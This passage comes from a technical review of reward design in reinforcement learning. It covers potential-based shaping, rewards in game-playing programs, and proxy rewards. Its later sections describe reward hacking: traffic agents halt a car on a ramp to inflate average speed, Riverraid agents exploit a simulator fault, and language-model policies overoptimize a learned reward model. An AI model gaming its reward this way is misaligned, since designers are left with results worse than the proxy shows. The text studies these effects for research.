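Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested three earlier methods that do have such a proof. One takes back all the bonuses at the end of an episode, another takes back each bonus after a delay, and the third reduces the bonuses to zero before training ends. In Montezuma's Revenge, none did better than plain RND. Long episodes are a likely reason the first method failed. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps earlier requires a final penalty of about 23,000.

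Forbes and colleagues' own method changes a bonus only when it would alter which action is best. Suppose the best action is worth 10 in task reward and 1 in present and future bonuses, and another action is worth 9 and 3. The second action's total would be 12, compared with 11 for the best action, so the method cuts its bonuses to just under 2. If the second action were worth only 7 in task reward, its total would be 10, and the method would leave its bonuses alone. The agent can therefore keep receiving bonuses that depend on its actions throughout training. They report that the method improved on plain RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

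The proof for the ideal version requires the exact long-term value of each action. An agent that knew these values for the task would already know how to act and wouldn't need a bonus. In practice the method relies on the agent's own estimates, which are least reliable early in training, when it most needs help exploring.

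## Shaping rewards that agents exploit and shaping rewards they cannot

A shaping reward, unlike an exploration bonus, is given for progress on the task itself, such as getting closer to a goal. Agents can exploit some shaping rewards once they are capable enough to collect them repeatedly. Others are safe for an agent of unlimited capability, but not for every weaker agent.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

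*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv describes the balancing stage in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998). At each step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, the position of the handlebars, and how fast each was changing. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. The 40 agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. In one run, none of the first 151 attempts covered more than 7 metres.

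Riding a bicycle to a distant goal is harder to learn from the final result alone, because an agent that steers at random will hardly ever arrive. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledge that their reward function rewarded this behaviour, in a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

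The bicycle, circling with a radius of 20 metres, gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap and loses the same distance during the other half. If the reward is proportional to the metres gained, with no penalty for metres lost, 25 laps earn about as much as riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away, and the agent can earn more by continuing to circle.

An agent that has not yet learned to balance cannot exploit this reward, because it falls within 7 metres and the circle is about 126 metres long. A designer who tested the reward only on such agents would not have found the flaw.

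Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. The designer adds 3 points for every step forward between positions. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can always gain another point by going forward and back once more, and it never has a reason to finish.

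### Charging for the way back

The remedy is to take the reward away again when the agent loses the progress it was paid for. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the objective. In Klassen's row, the four positions can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still adds 3 points, but a step back now deducts 3, so a trip forward and back costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

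To see why this works in general, take a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up the extra rewards with discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, as did the scores that Lidayan and colleagues attached to histories. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as the path gets longer, leaving only −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy's return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The extra reward adds up to the same total whether or not the agent goes around a loop, so it gives the agent no reason to loop.

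If episodes end, the final state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the last term remains, and the agent is rewarded according to which state the episode ends in.

The argument applies to every policy, so shaping of this kind also preserves nearly optimal policies, as Klassen notes. An agent that falls at most d short of the best possible return on its shaped reward also falls at most d short on the designer's objective. The general bound for a slightly wrong reward, 2b / (1 − γ) + d, therefore shrinks to d, even if the extra rewards are large.

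The same method repairs the bonus for arriving at the door, which had made planners of depth 3 or more walk back and forth for ever. Let the door have a potential of 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.2105, and let the start and the goal have a potential of zero. Arriving at the door still pays 0.95 × 0.2105 = 0.2, but going back to the start now costs 0.2105. Entering the goal also gives up the potential, so it is worth 1 − 0.2105 = 0.7895. For a planner at the door, going back once before entering is worth

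−0.2105 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 0.7895 = 0.6920

Entering at once is better by 0.0975, the same difference as without shaping, when the two options are worth 1 and 0.9025. The planner that looks one step ahead still computes 0.2 for going to the door and nothing for waiting, so the shaping still guides it.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of extra reward is safe in general. The idea is easiest to follow for an extra reward that depends only on the two states of a move. Suppose the agent can go from s straight to the end of the episode, or go there by way of s′. The extra reward is the same on both routes if

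F(s, s′) + γF(s′, end) = F(s, end)

If this holds for every pair of states, we can define Φ(s) as −F(s, end), and the equation becomes F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). So if an extra reward does not have this form, then for some pair of states it adds more to one route than to the other. If the designer's objective slightly favours the route that receives less extra reward, the agent will take the wrong one.

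This proves only that the extra reward does harm in some environment with some objective. The course notes *Inverse RL* state that the converse holds if the environment's transitions can be anything. In a particular environment, other extra rewards can be harmless. For example, a plain bonus of 0.05 at the door did not mislead planners of any depth. Scaling up the whole objective is also harmless, but the designer has to know the objective first. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the environment is left with the potential-based form.

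### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof concerns the best behaviour over the whole future. A planner that looks only n steps ahead cuts the sum off early, which leaves two terms, γⁿΦ(sₙ) and −Φ(s₀). The second is the same for every plan, so the planner acts as if it scored each plan by the plain objective plus the discounted potential of the state where the plan ends. Chess programs have long worked this way, searching a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the positions where the search stops, for example by counting pieces. A potential equal to the lead in pieces rewards the program for taking a queen and penalizes it for losing its own.

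A poor estimate of the value of these final states can mislead a planner. Suppose the designer gives the door a potential of 2, although being there is worth only 1 to the designer.

| Planning depth | Designer's return without shaping | With a potential of 0.2105 | With a potential of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 to 13 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| 15 or more | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

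From the start, a planner of depth 2 can go to the door and enter, which is worth 0.95. It can also wait one step and then go to the door, which is worth 0.95² × 2 = 1.805 because the plan ends there. The planner therefore waits, repeats the calculation, and never leaves the start. Planners of depth 3 to 13 may reach the door, but they leave it again because their highest-valued plans also end there. At depth 15, a plan that ends at the door is worth at most 0.95¹⁵ × 2 from the start, or about 0.93. This is less than the 0.95 for entering, so the planner behaves correctly.

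With potential-based shaping, unlike with the plain bonus, an engineer who keeps improving the planner has reason to expect that any harm will eventually stop. The next improvement still may not help. In this example, the designer loses everything when the planner goes from depth 1 to depth 2.

The best potential would be the true value of each state, meaning the highest return the designer can expect from there. In the door example, that is 0.95 at the start and 1 at the door. With this potential, going to the door and entering both score zero and any other action scores less, so the agent can choose the best action by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knows these values has already solved the task.

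Sorg compared scoring final states with choosing the reward freely. Any function that scores final states can be written as a potential-based reward, so the best reward from a set that includes potential-based rewards does at least as well. Sorg tested whether it does better in a marble maze and in Othello, where the planners looked 2, 16 or 32 moves ahead. The freely chosen rewards outperformed scoring final states with several kinds of planner, including UCT, the sampling planner from the earlier Othello experiments.

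Sorg concludes that for some agents and environments even the best shaping reward falls short of the best reward. The agent in the dark room illustrates why. Potentials attached to its states would cancel in its faulty model just as they would in a correct one, leaving its plans, and so its score, unchanged. The penalty for places that it predicted badly raised its score because such a penalty does not cancel. This cancellation prevents potential-based shaping from misleading a perfect planner, but also from correcting a planner whose only fault is a wrong model.

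### The same effect from different starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a simpler description of what the shaping does for agents that learn a table of values. It compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward as well as the objective and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives only the objective, but each of its entries Q(s, a) starts at Φ(s). The paper proves that if both agents have the same experiences, their entries always change by the same amounts.

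The first agent moves its entry by a fraction of

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

Each of the second agent's entries is higher by the potential of its state. When this agent subtracts its old entry for s from its new estimate, r plus γ times the best entry in s′, the higher starting values contribute γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s), so the difference is the same expression. The same argument applies at each later step. Within any one state, the second agent's entries are all higher by the same number, so the order of the actions and the gaps between them are the same in both tables. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on these gaps, so under them the two agents behave identically.

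A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is. The agent in the door example first estimates that the door is worth 0.2105, then corrects the estimate as it gains experience. Unlike a count-based exploration bonus, the extra 0.2 for arriving at the door never gets smaller, but its effect on behaviour disappears as the agent learns.

How much a guess helps depends on its quality. Ng and colleagues used a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where every step costs 1 point and a move succeeds 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the number of steps still to go. They also tried half that amount. A second grid had four numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order before it went to the goal. There the potential was

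Φ = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is the estimated number of steps needed to go directly to the goal and n is the number of flags collected so far. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8 points. The agent gets these points once per flag, since it cannot collect the same flag twice. Klassen's reading of the experiments is that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

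Poor guesses can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent has to find a goal, the time it takes to first reach it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. If they are too high, and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially, because high starting values push the agent to try new actions, as slightly negative rewards did in Fish-or-Bait. So a potential that is much too low may keep an agent from finding the optimal policy in a reasonable time, even though it doesn't change which policy is optimal.

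Policy gradient methods get even less from the shaping. They keep no table, but directly raise the probability of actions that were followed by high returns. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the expected update of such a method unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. From any state s onwards, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s) whichever action the agent chose there. Because this sum is the same for every action, it gives no information about which was better, and its effect averages out.

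### Rewards that adapt to the learner

Gupta and colleagues wanted designers to be able to use hints that are not potentials and may be wrong. In their method, the agent trains on a mixture,

R(s, a) = f(s, a) + w₁ · objective + w₂ · hint

where f is a further function that the method can adjust. An inner process trains the agent on R. An outer process judges the trained agent by the designer's objective alone, and then adjusts f and the two weights. This is a form of the optimal reward problem, and Gupta and colleagues name the work of Singh and colleagues as their inspiration. If the hint were the original reward for riding towards the goal, the outer process could observe that the circling agent never arrives and reduce w₂, if necessary to zero. Gupta and colleagues report good results on tasks from small simulations to complex control problems, even with badly chosen hints.

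Many mixtures may be equally good by this standard, including one that ignores the hint. To choose among them, the outer process also adjusts the agent's discount factor and is penalized slightly for setting it high. An agent with a low discount factor can do well only if its reward points to the right action almost immediately. Frequent reward alone is not enough, as the acrobot's constant −1 per step showed.

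This method reduces the hint's weight when the hint hurts the agent's score on the objective, not as the agent becomes more skilled. If the hint is sound, the penalty on the discount factor favours keeping it, even for a learner that would eventually do equally well without it. The mixture can also compensate for a flaw in the learning algorithm. Common policy gradient methods leave out a discount term, which biases their updates, and Gupta and colleagues prove that a suitable reward and discount factor can restore the correct updates. Longer training with the same algorithm would not remove that bias, so the designed reward may remain useful indefinitely in such cases.

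In the doctoral thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a teacher computes new rewards as the learner's policy changes. The teacher already knows an optimal policy and the value of each state. It periodically examines the learner's current policy and chooses the reward from which a learner with that policy would learn most. Two learners with different policies can therefore receive different rewards for the same task. Devidze tested this in a grid of rooms and on a line where the agent has to pick up a key before going to the goal.

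The teacher aims to give the most informative reward at each stage, so the extra reward does not necessarily shrink as the learner improves. It does not need to shrink if the best behaviour under each designed reward is also best for the task, an invariance that Devidze lists among the properties of a good reward. A greater restriction is that the teacher needs an optimal policy, which nobody has for the tasks on which designers most need help. The thesis also proposes a method without a teacher, in which the agent learns its own extra reward from the objective and combines it with an exploration bonus.

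About twenty years after the original bicycle experiments, other researchers used newer learning algorithms to train a single agent to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to the goal without a shaping reward. This fits the convergence claim, although an agent that can learn without a shaping reward might still learn faster with a good one.

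## Strong game-playing programs: reward for winning alone, or for more

Games can test the convergence claim with very strong agents and an objective that designers can write down exactly, because the rules determine who wins. If designed rewards matter less as agents improve, the best programs should need little more than a reward for winning. One family of programs did reach superhuman strength that way. Others used additional rewards all the way to champion level, either because the agents learned too slowly without them or because their designers wanted more than wins.

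### AlphaZero and the result alone

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing during the game. In chess, it overtook the world-champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. The fully trained program won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

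Such a rare reward was enough partly because AlphaZero trained by self-play, choosing the moves for both sides. An untrained program playing Stockfish would lose every game, and a reward of −1 every time gives no information about which moves were better. In self-play the opponent is always equally strong, so the program still gets a mix of wins and losses as it improves.

The program also looks ahead. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of the game's expected result. Before each move, a tree search explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, and returns its own probabilities π(a), which are usually better. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce, for each position,

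(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the actual result. (The full formula also includes a term that keeps the network's parameters small.) The first part moves the estimate towards the result, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. So the network has something to learn from every move, although the reward comes once per game.

The estimate v provides guidance that a designer might otherwise give through a shaping reward, such as one for taking the queen. AlphaZero learns that positions with an extra queen usually lead to a win, so its search favours them. If taking the queen loses the game, training lowers the estimate for positions like that one. In terms of potential-based shaping, v is a learned approximation to the best potential, the true value of each state. Go programmers could hardly have written a good potential by hand. According to *Learning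 to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, no scientist had found successful heuristics for Go, and programs had to learn them from games.

AlphaZero's success shows that the plain objective can be enough for superhuman play. A better reward might still have turned some of the 72 draws into wins, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from reward design. AlphaZero also relies on an exact simulator, which lets the search try out moves before playing them.

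### OpenAI Five's rewards for gold, kills and buildings

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each team sees only part of the map. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps for an agent, compared with about 80 moves for chess. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the game mostly by self-play. A neural network chose its actions directly, without a tree search. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

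The designers wanted it to win, but trained it on a much longer list of rewards, which they wrote at the start from their own knowledge of the game. These are some of the main ones:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero concerned |
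| Gaining a point of experience | 0.002 | The hero concerned |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |

The penalty for a kill only reduces the total reward, because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience. A thousand units of gold earn 6 points, more than winning does. The designers multiplied every reward except the one for the result by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, to keep the later stages of the game from dominating training. A barracks that falls after 40 minutes is worth about 0.8 points. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so the two teams could not both gain from a long game spent collecting gold.

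Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that its guarantees don't apply. They don't apply to the reward for gold, for example, because a hero earns reward when it gains gold but loses none when it spends or loses gold. The reward for health is closer to potential-based shaping, because a hero that loses health also loses the reward it earned for that health.

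Credit within the team raised a separate problem. If a hero receives reward for what its teammates do, its own good and bad actions are harder to tell apart. If it receives reward only for its own actions, it has little reason to help the others. The designers set the balance with a number τ, which they called team spirit:

rᵢ = (1 − τ) · ρᵢ + τ · ρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team's average, and rᵢ is what that hero receives. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing. At τ = 0.3, the hero who earned 10 receives 7.6 and the others receive 0.6 each, while at τ = 1 all five receive 2.

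The objective belongs to the whole team, which corresponds to τ = 1. OpenAI started at 0.3 and raised τ to 1 during training. In comparison runs, 0 worked best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later on, but their comparison covered only early training.

OpenAI also brought the agent's discount factor closer to its own objective over the project. It lengthened the time horizon, the game time over which the agent takes future rewards into account, from 1 to 14 minutes. In a separate experiment, the researchers took an agent trained with a 3-minute horizon and trained it further with longer ones. The agent won more games with longer horizons, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. As with the planners that had more data, a better agent could use a discount factor closer to its designer's.

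OpenAI also ran a small experiment in which the agent received reward only for winning or losing. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away is discounted to less than a millionth of its full value. The researchers therefore lengthened the horizon to an hour, so that the same win kept nearly half its value. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a scripted program consistently. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for the scripted program and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. On this scale, a player rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games.

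The agent needed far more experience than one with the full reward to reach the same level. It played the early game less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game, as one would expect if learning spreads backwards from the result. The experiment was much smaller than the main training run, so the gap between 155 and 254 doesn't measure the effect of the reward. The experiment shows that the extra rewards greatly sped up learning, but not whether an agent trained on results alone would catch up after ten months.

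There is some evidence that the shaped reward had become an imperfect guide to winning. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the model's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, and Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had not found the improvement. The designers also penalised heroes for leaving assigned areas, because early agents tended to move around as a group of five, which gave up resources elsewhere on the map. A later comparison with and without these assignments found little benefit from them.

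### Evolved rewards in capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) let a second process choose the rewards for agents playing capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each of 30 agents had its own reward weights for 13 events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent, and learned from the resulting reward. Agents that lost too often copied the policy and reward weights of better ones, with occasional random changes of 20% to the weights. The agents' win rates thus determined which rewards were kept, much as in the optimal reward problem, and Jaderberg and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues as a source of the idea. Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this shrank, while the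 reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for a capture by the opponents doubled. The finished agents won more often than strong human players. A baseline agent rewarded only for the match result learned nothing. On a version of the task without opponents, agents with evolved rewards captured 23 flags per match, while otherwise similar agents with the game's standard points captured 14.

The baseline's failure is weaker evidence against rewarding only wins than it appears. Jaderberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in games of 4,500 steps. At that rate, a win has only about 1% of its full value 460 steps before the end, so for most of the game the agent had practically no reward to work towards. OpenAI's longer horizon may be one reason its agent did learn from results.

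In both video games, the agents were still being rewarded for intermediate events when they reached their highest strength. OpenAI had changed how heroes shared these rewards and how far ahead the agent looked, and evolution had changed the rewards' weights in capture the flag. The agents may still have needed the extra rewards, or they may have needed them only at first. Both experiments that rewarded only the result started from untrained agents, so they can't distinguish these explanations. A direct test would be to train a strong agent further on wins alone and see whether it improves more than it would with further training on the full reward.

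### KataGo's reward for a larger margin

KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains in much the same way as AlphaZero, but its search also takes the margin of victory into account. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that it reached superhuman strength in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. If x is the final score difference from KataGo's side, its search maximises the expected value of

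u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first part is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, usually 19, and x₀ is the score the network predicts at the start of each search. Wu set the weight c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. Because the arctan curve flattens, scoring 20 points more than predicted adds 0.21 at a weight of 0.4, but the next 20 points add only 0.08. The reward therefore encourages the program to take safe points but gives it little incentive to gamble on a huge victory.

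Wu added the score part to make KataGo more useful for analysing people's games and for playing handicap games, in which the weaker player gets extra moves at the start. A program that maximises only its chance of winning is indifferent between winning by half a point and winning by thirty. Once it is almost sure to win, its choices are a poor guide to which moves are best. At the start of a handicap game, nearly every move looks equally lost to it. With the score included, the program can still rank moves in both situations. Wu mentions that score also helps training, because it gives the program something to learn from positions where the winner is already clear. In the forum discussion *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu, posting as lightvector, says that KataGo aims to maximise this sum of a win–loss part and a score part.

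This preference can make KataGo win fewer games. At a weight of 0.4, one point more than predicted is worth as much as an increase of about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of winning, so the search may accept a slightly riskier move for a better score. The general bound on a wrong reward allows a much larger drop in the chance of winning, of up to 40 percentage points, because the score part can differ by up to 0.8 between two outcomes and a win is worth 2 more than a loss. Wu tested several parts of KataGo by removing them, but not this one, so its effect on games won is unknown.

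One of those tests removed a different use of the score, in which KataGo's network learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. Without these predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Wu argues that a wrong ownership prediction shows which part of the board the network misjudged, while a lost game alone doesn't. Shaping rewards are meant to give such detailed feedback, but predicting ownership gives it without changing what the program tries to maximise. The benefit lasted to the end of the two-day test runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional.

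For a perfect player, the score part would be harmless. At a weight of 0.4, every win is worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6. Go involves no chance, so a perfect player knows whether each move leads to a win or a loss against best play, and the score could only decide between two winning moves or two losing ones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, but it is not perfect. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that opponents trained specifically against it could defeat it. KataGo still has to choose between moves whose results are uncertain, and the score can then lead it to choose a move that wins less often. Better play should make such choices rarer, but Wu would still have reason to keep the score, because people who study their games with KataGo need to know which winning move is best.

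## Approximate rewards under more capable learners

A designer can reward winning at Go exactly, but one who wants smooth traffic, healthy patients or good writing usually has to train on a proxy reward. The convergence claim doesn't cover this case, because the designer can't use the objective itself as the reward, even for a strong agent. As the agent grows more capable, its behaviour gets closer to the best behaviour for the proxy, which may make the results better or worse for the designer.

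### Nine proxies in four simulated environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine proxies in simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent only on a proxy and scored it on the designer's objective. To make the agents more capable, they mainly enlarged the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

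| Designer's objective | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks score lower on the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short journeys, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes, suddenly |
| | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID: low health, economic and political costs | Gives health too little weight | No |
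| | Leaves out political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid: many points, smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| | Penalises shooting | No |
| Diabetes: low expected cost of treatment | Counts medical risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

Reward hacking therefore appeared in five of the nine settings. In four of them, the score on the objective dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. As in the door example, tests on weaker agents may not predict it.

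One of the traffic settings shows what happens at such a threshold. Cars on a ramp have to join a busy highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. The agent controls how hard the other cars accelerate or brake, and it observes the position and speed of those cars and their immediate neighbours. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards the average speed of all cars.

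Agents with small networks merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and never merge, because this raises the average speed, which they are rewarded for. Suppose that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 drive at 27 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the others drive at 30, and the average over all 21 cars is 28.6. Over three kilometres, this saves the other 20 drivers about 11 seconds each, but the passenger on the ramp never arrives. Average speed is a reasonable substitute for journey time while every car keeps moving, but a stopped car lowers the average by only a limited amount, however long its journey takes.

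One of the researchers labelled the trained policies in this setting as acceptable or problematic by their score on the objective, leaving out the ambiguous ones. Seven of the remaining 23 were problematic. The researchers then tested whether a designer could find the problematic policies without measuring journey times, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted agent whose network had one hidden layer of four units. The best of three detectors gave a problematic policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one 71% of the time and the worst 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

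This was the only setting in which the proxy and the objective were negatively correlated. In other settings, agents hacked proxies that had a strong positive correlation with the objective, so a designer can't rely on such a correlation to prevent hacking.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other abilities. In traffic, agents that could control their acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but did worse on the objective. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent better information, but the proxy reward hardly changed and the objective fell slightly. A designer who watched only the proxy would have missed both declines. In Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the score on the objective and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with this kind of proxy. As with the foraging agents,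 the effect of capability depends on which ability improves.

More capability also helped in one case, where the proxy penalised shooting. Larger networks flew more skilfully and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. However, some agents exploited a simulator fault that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

Whether the larger networks did better or worse on the diabetes task depends on what one takes the objective to be. They reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment was still more expensive overall. It was worse for a patient who wants the lowest expected cost, but many doctors would prefer it.

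These experiments kept each proxy fixed while the agent improved, so they test a reused reward and not the convergence claim itself.

### Language models and a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied a different kind of proxy. Developers often improve a language model, called the policy, using scores from a reward model, which is a second language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring how far this can improve the policy would take a very large number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the designer's objective. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised policies to score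 highly on the smaller models.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For both, they measured how far the result had moved from the starting policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the improvement in the gold score was close to

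best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score of 1 at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. At d = 4 the gold score is back where it started, but getting there would take about 24 million answers. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so policies could optimise against them further before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000.

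Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may continue to reward length when the answers have become far too long. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, each additional point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would not fall.

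An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. The same paper cites Khalaf and colleagues' (2025) analysis of best-of-n and similar methods, in which true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

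Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gave better answers at the start and gained less from optimisation. Both policies reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model faster.

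### Why the two studies differ

The studies agree more than these results suggest. In both, optimising a fixed proxy further could eventually make the result worse for the designer. This happened with longer training in Riverraid and with greater distance from the starting policy in the language models. The studies differ on the effect of the agent's size, which they measured differently. Pan and colleagues compared agents after training, when a larger network may have come much closer than a smaller one to the best behaviour for the proxy. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting points, which removes part of the advantage a stronger learner might have.

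The range of sizes also differed greatly. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, one five times the other. Testing two sizes can't reveal a threshold outside their range, and may miss one inside it.

The starting points probably also mattered. Both language models had already learned to write from large amounts of text and human demonstrations, so even the smaller one could produce an overlong answer from the first step. The traffic agents had to discover during training that a stationary car could raise the average speed, and only the larger networks did. If every agent can already carry out the exploit, extra capability makes little difference. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs were too weak to do.

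### Later tests with larger models

Later experiments have had mixed results on the effect of model size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that larger models may be less prone to crude mistakes.

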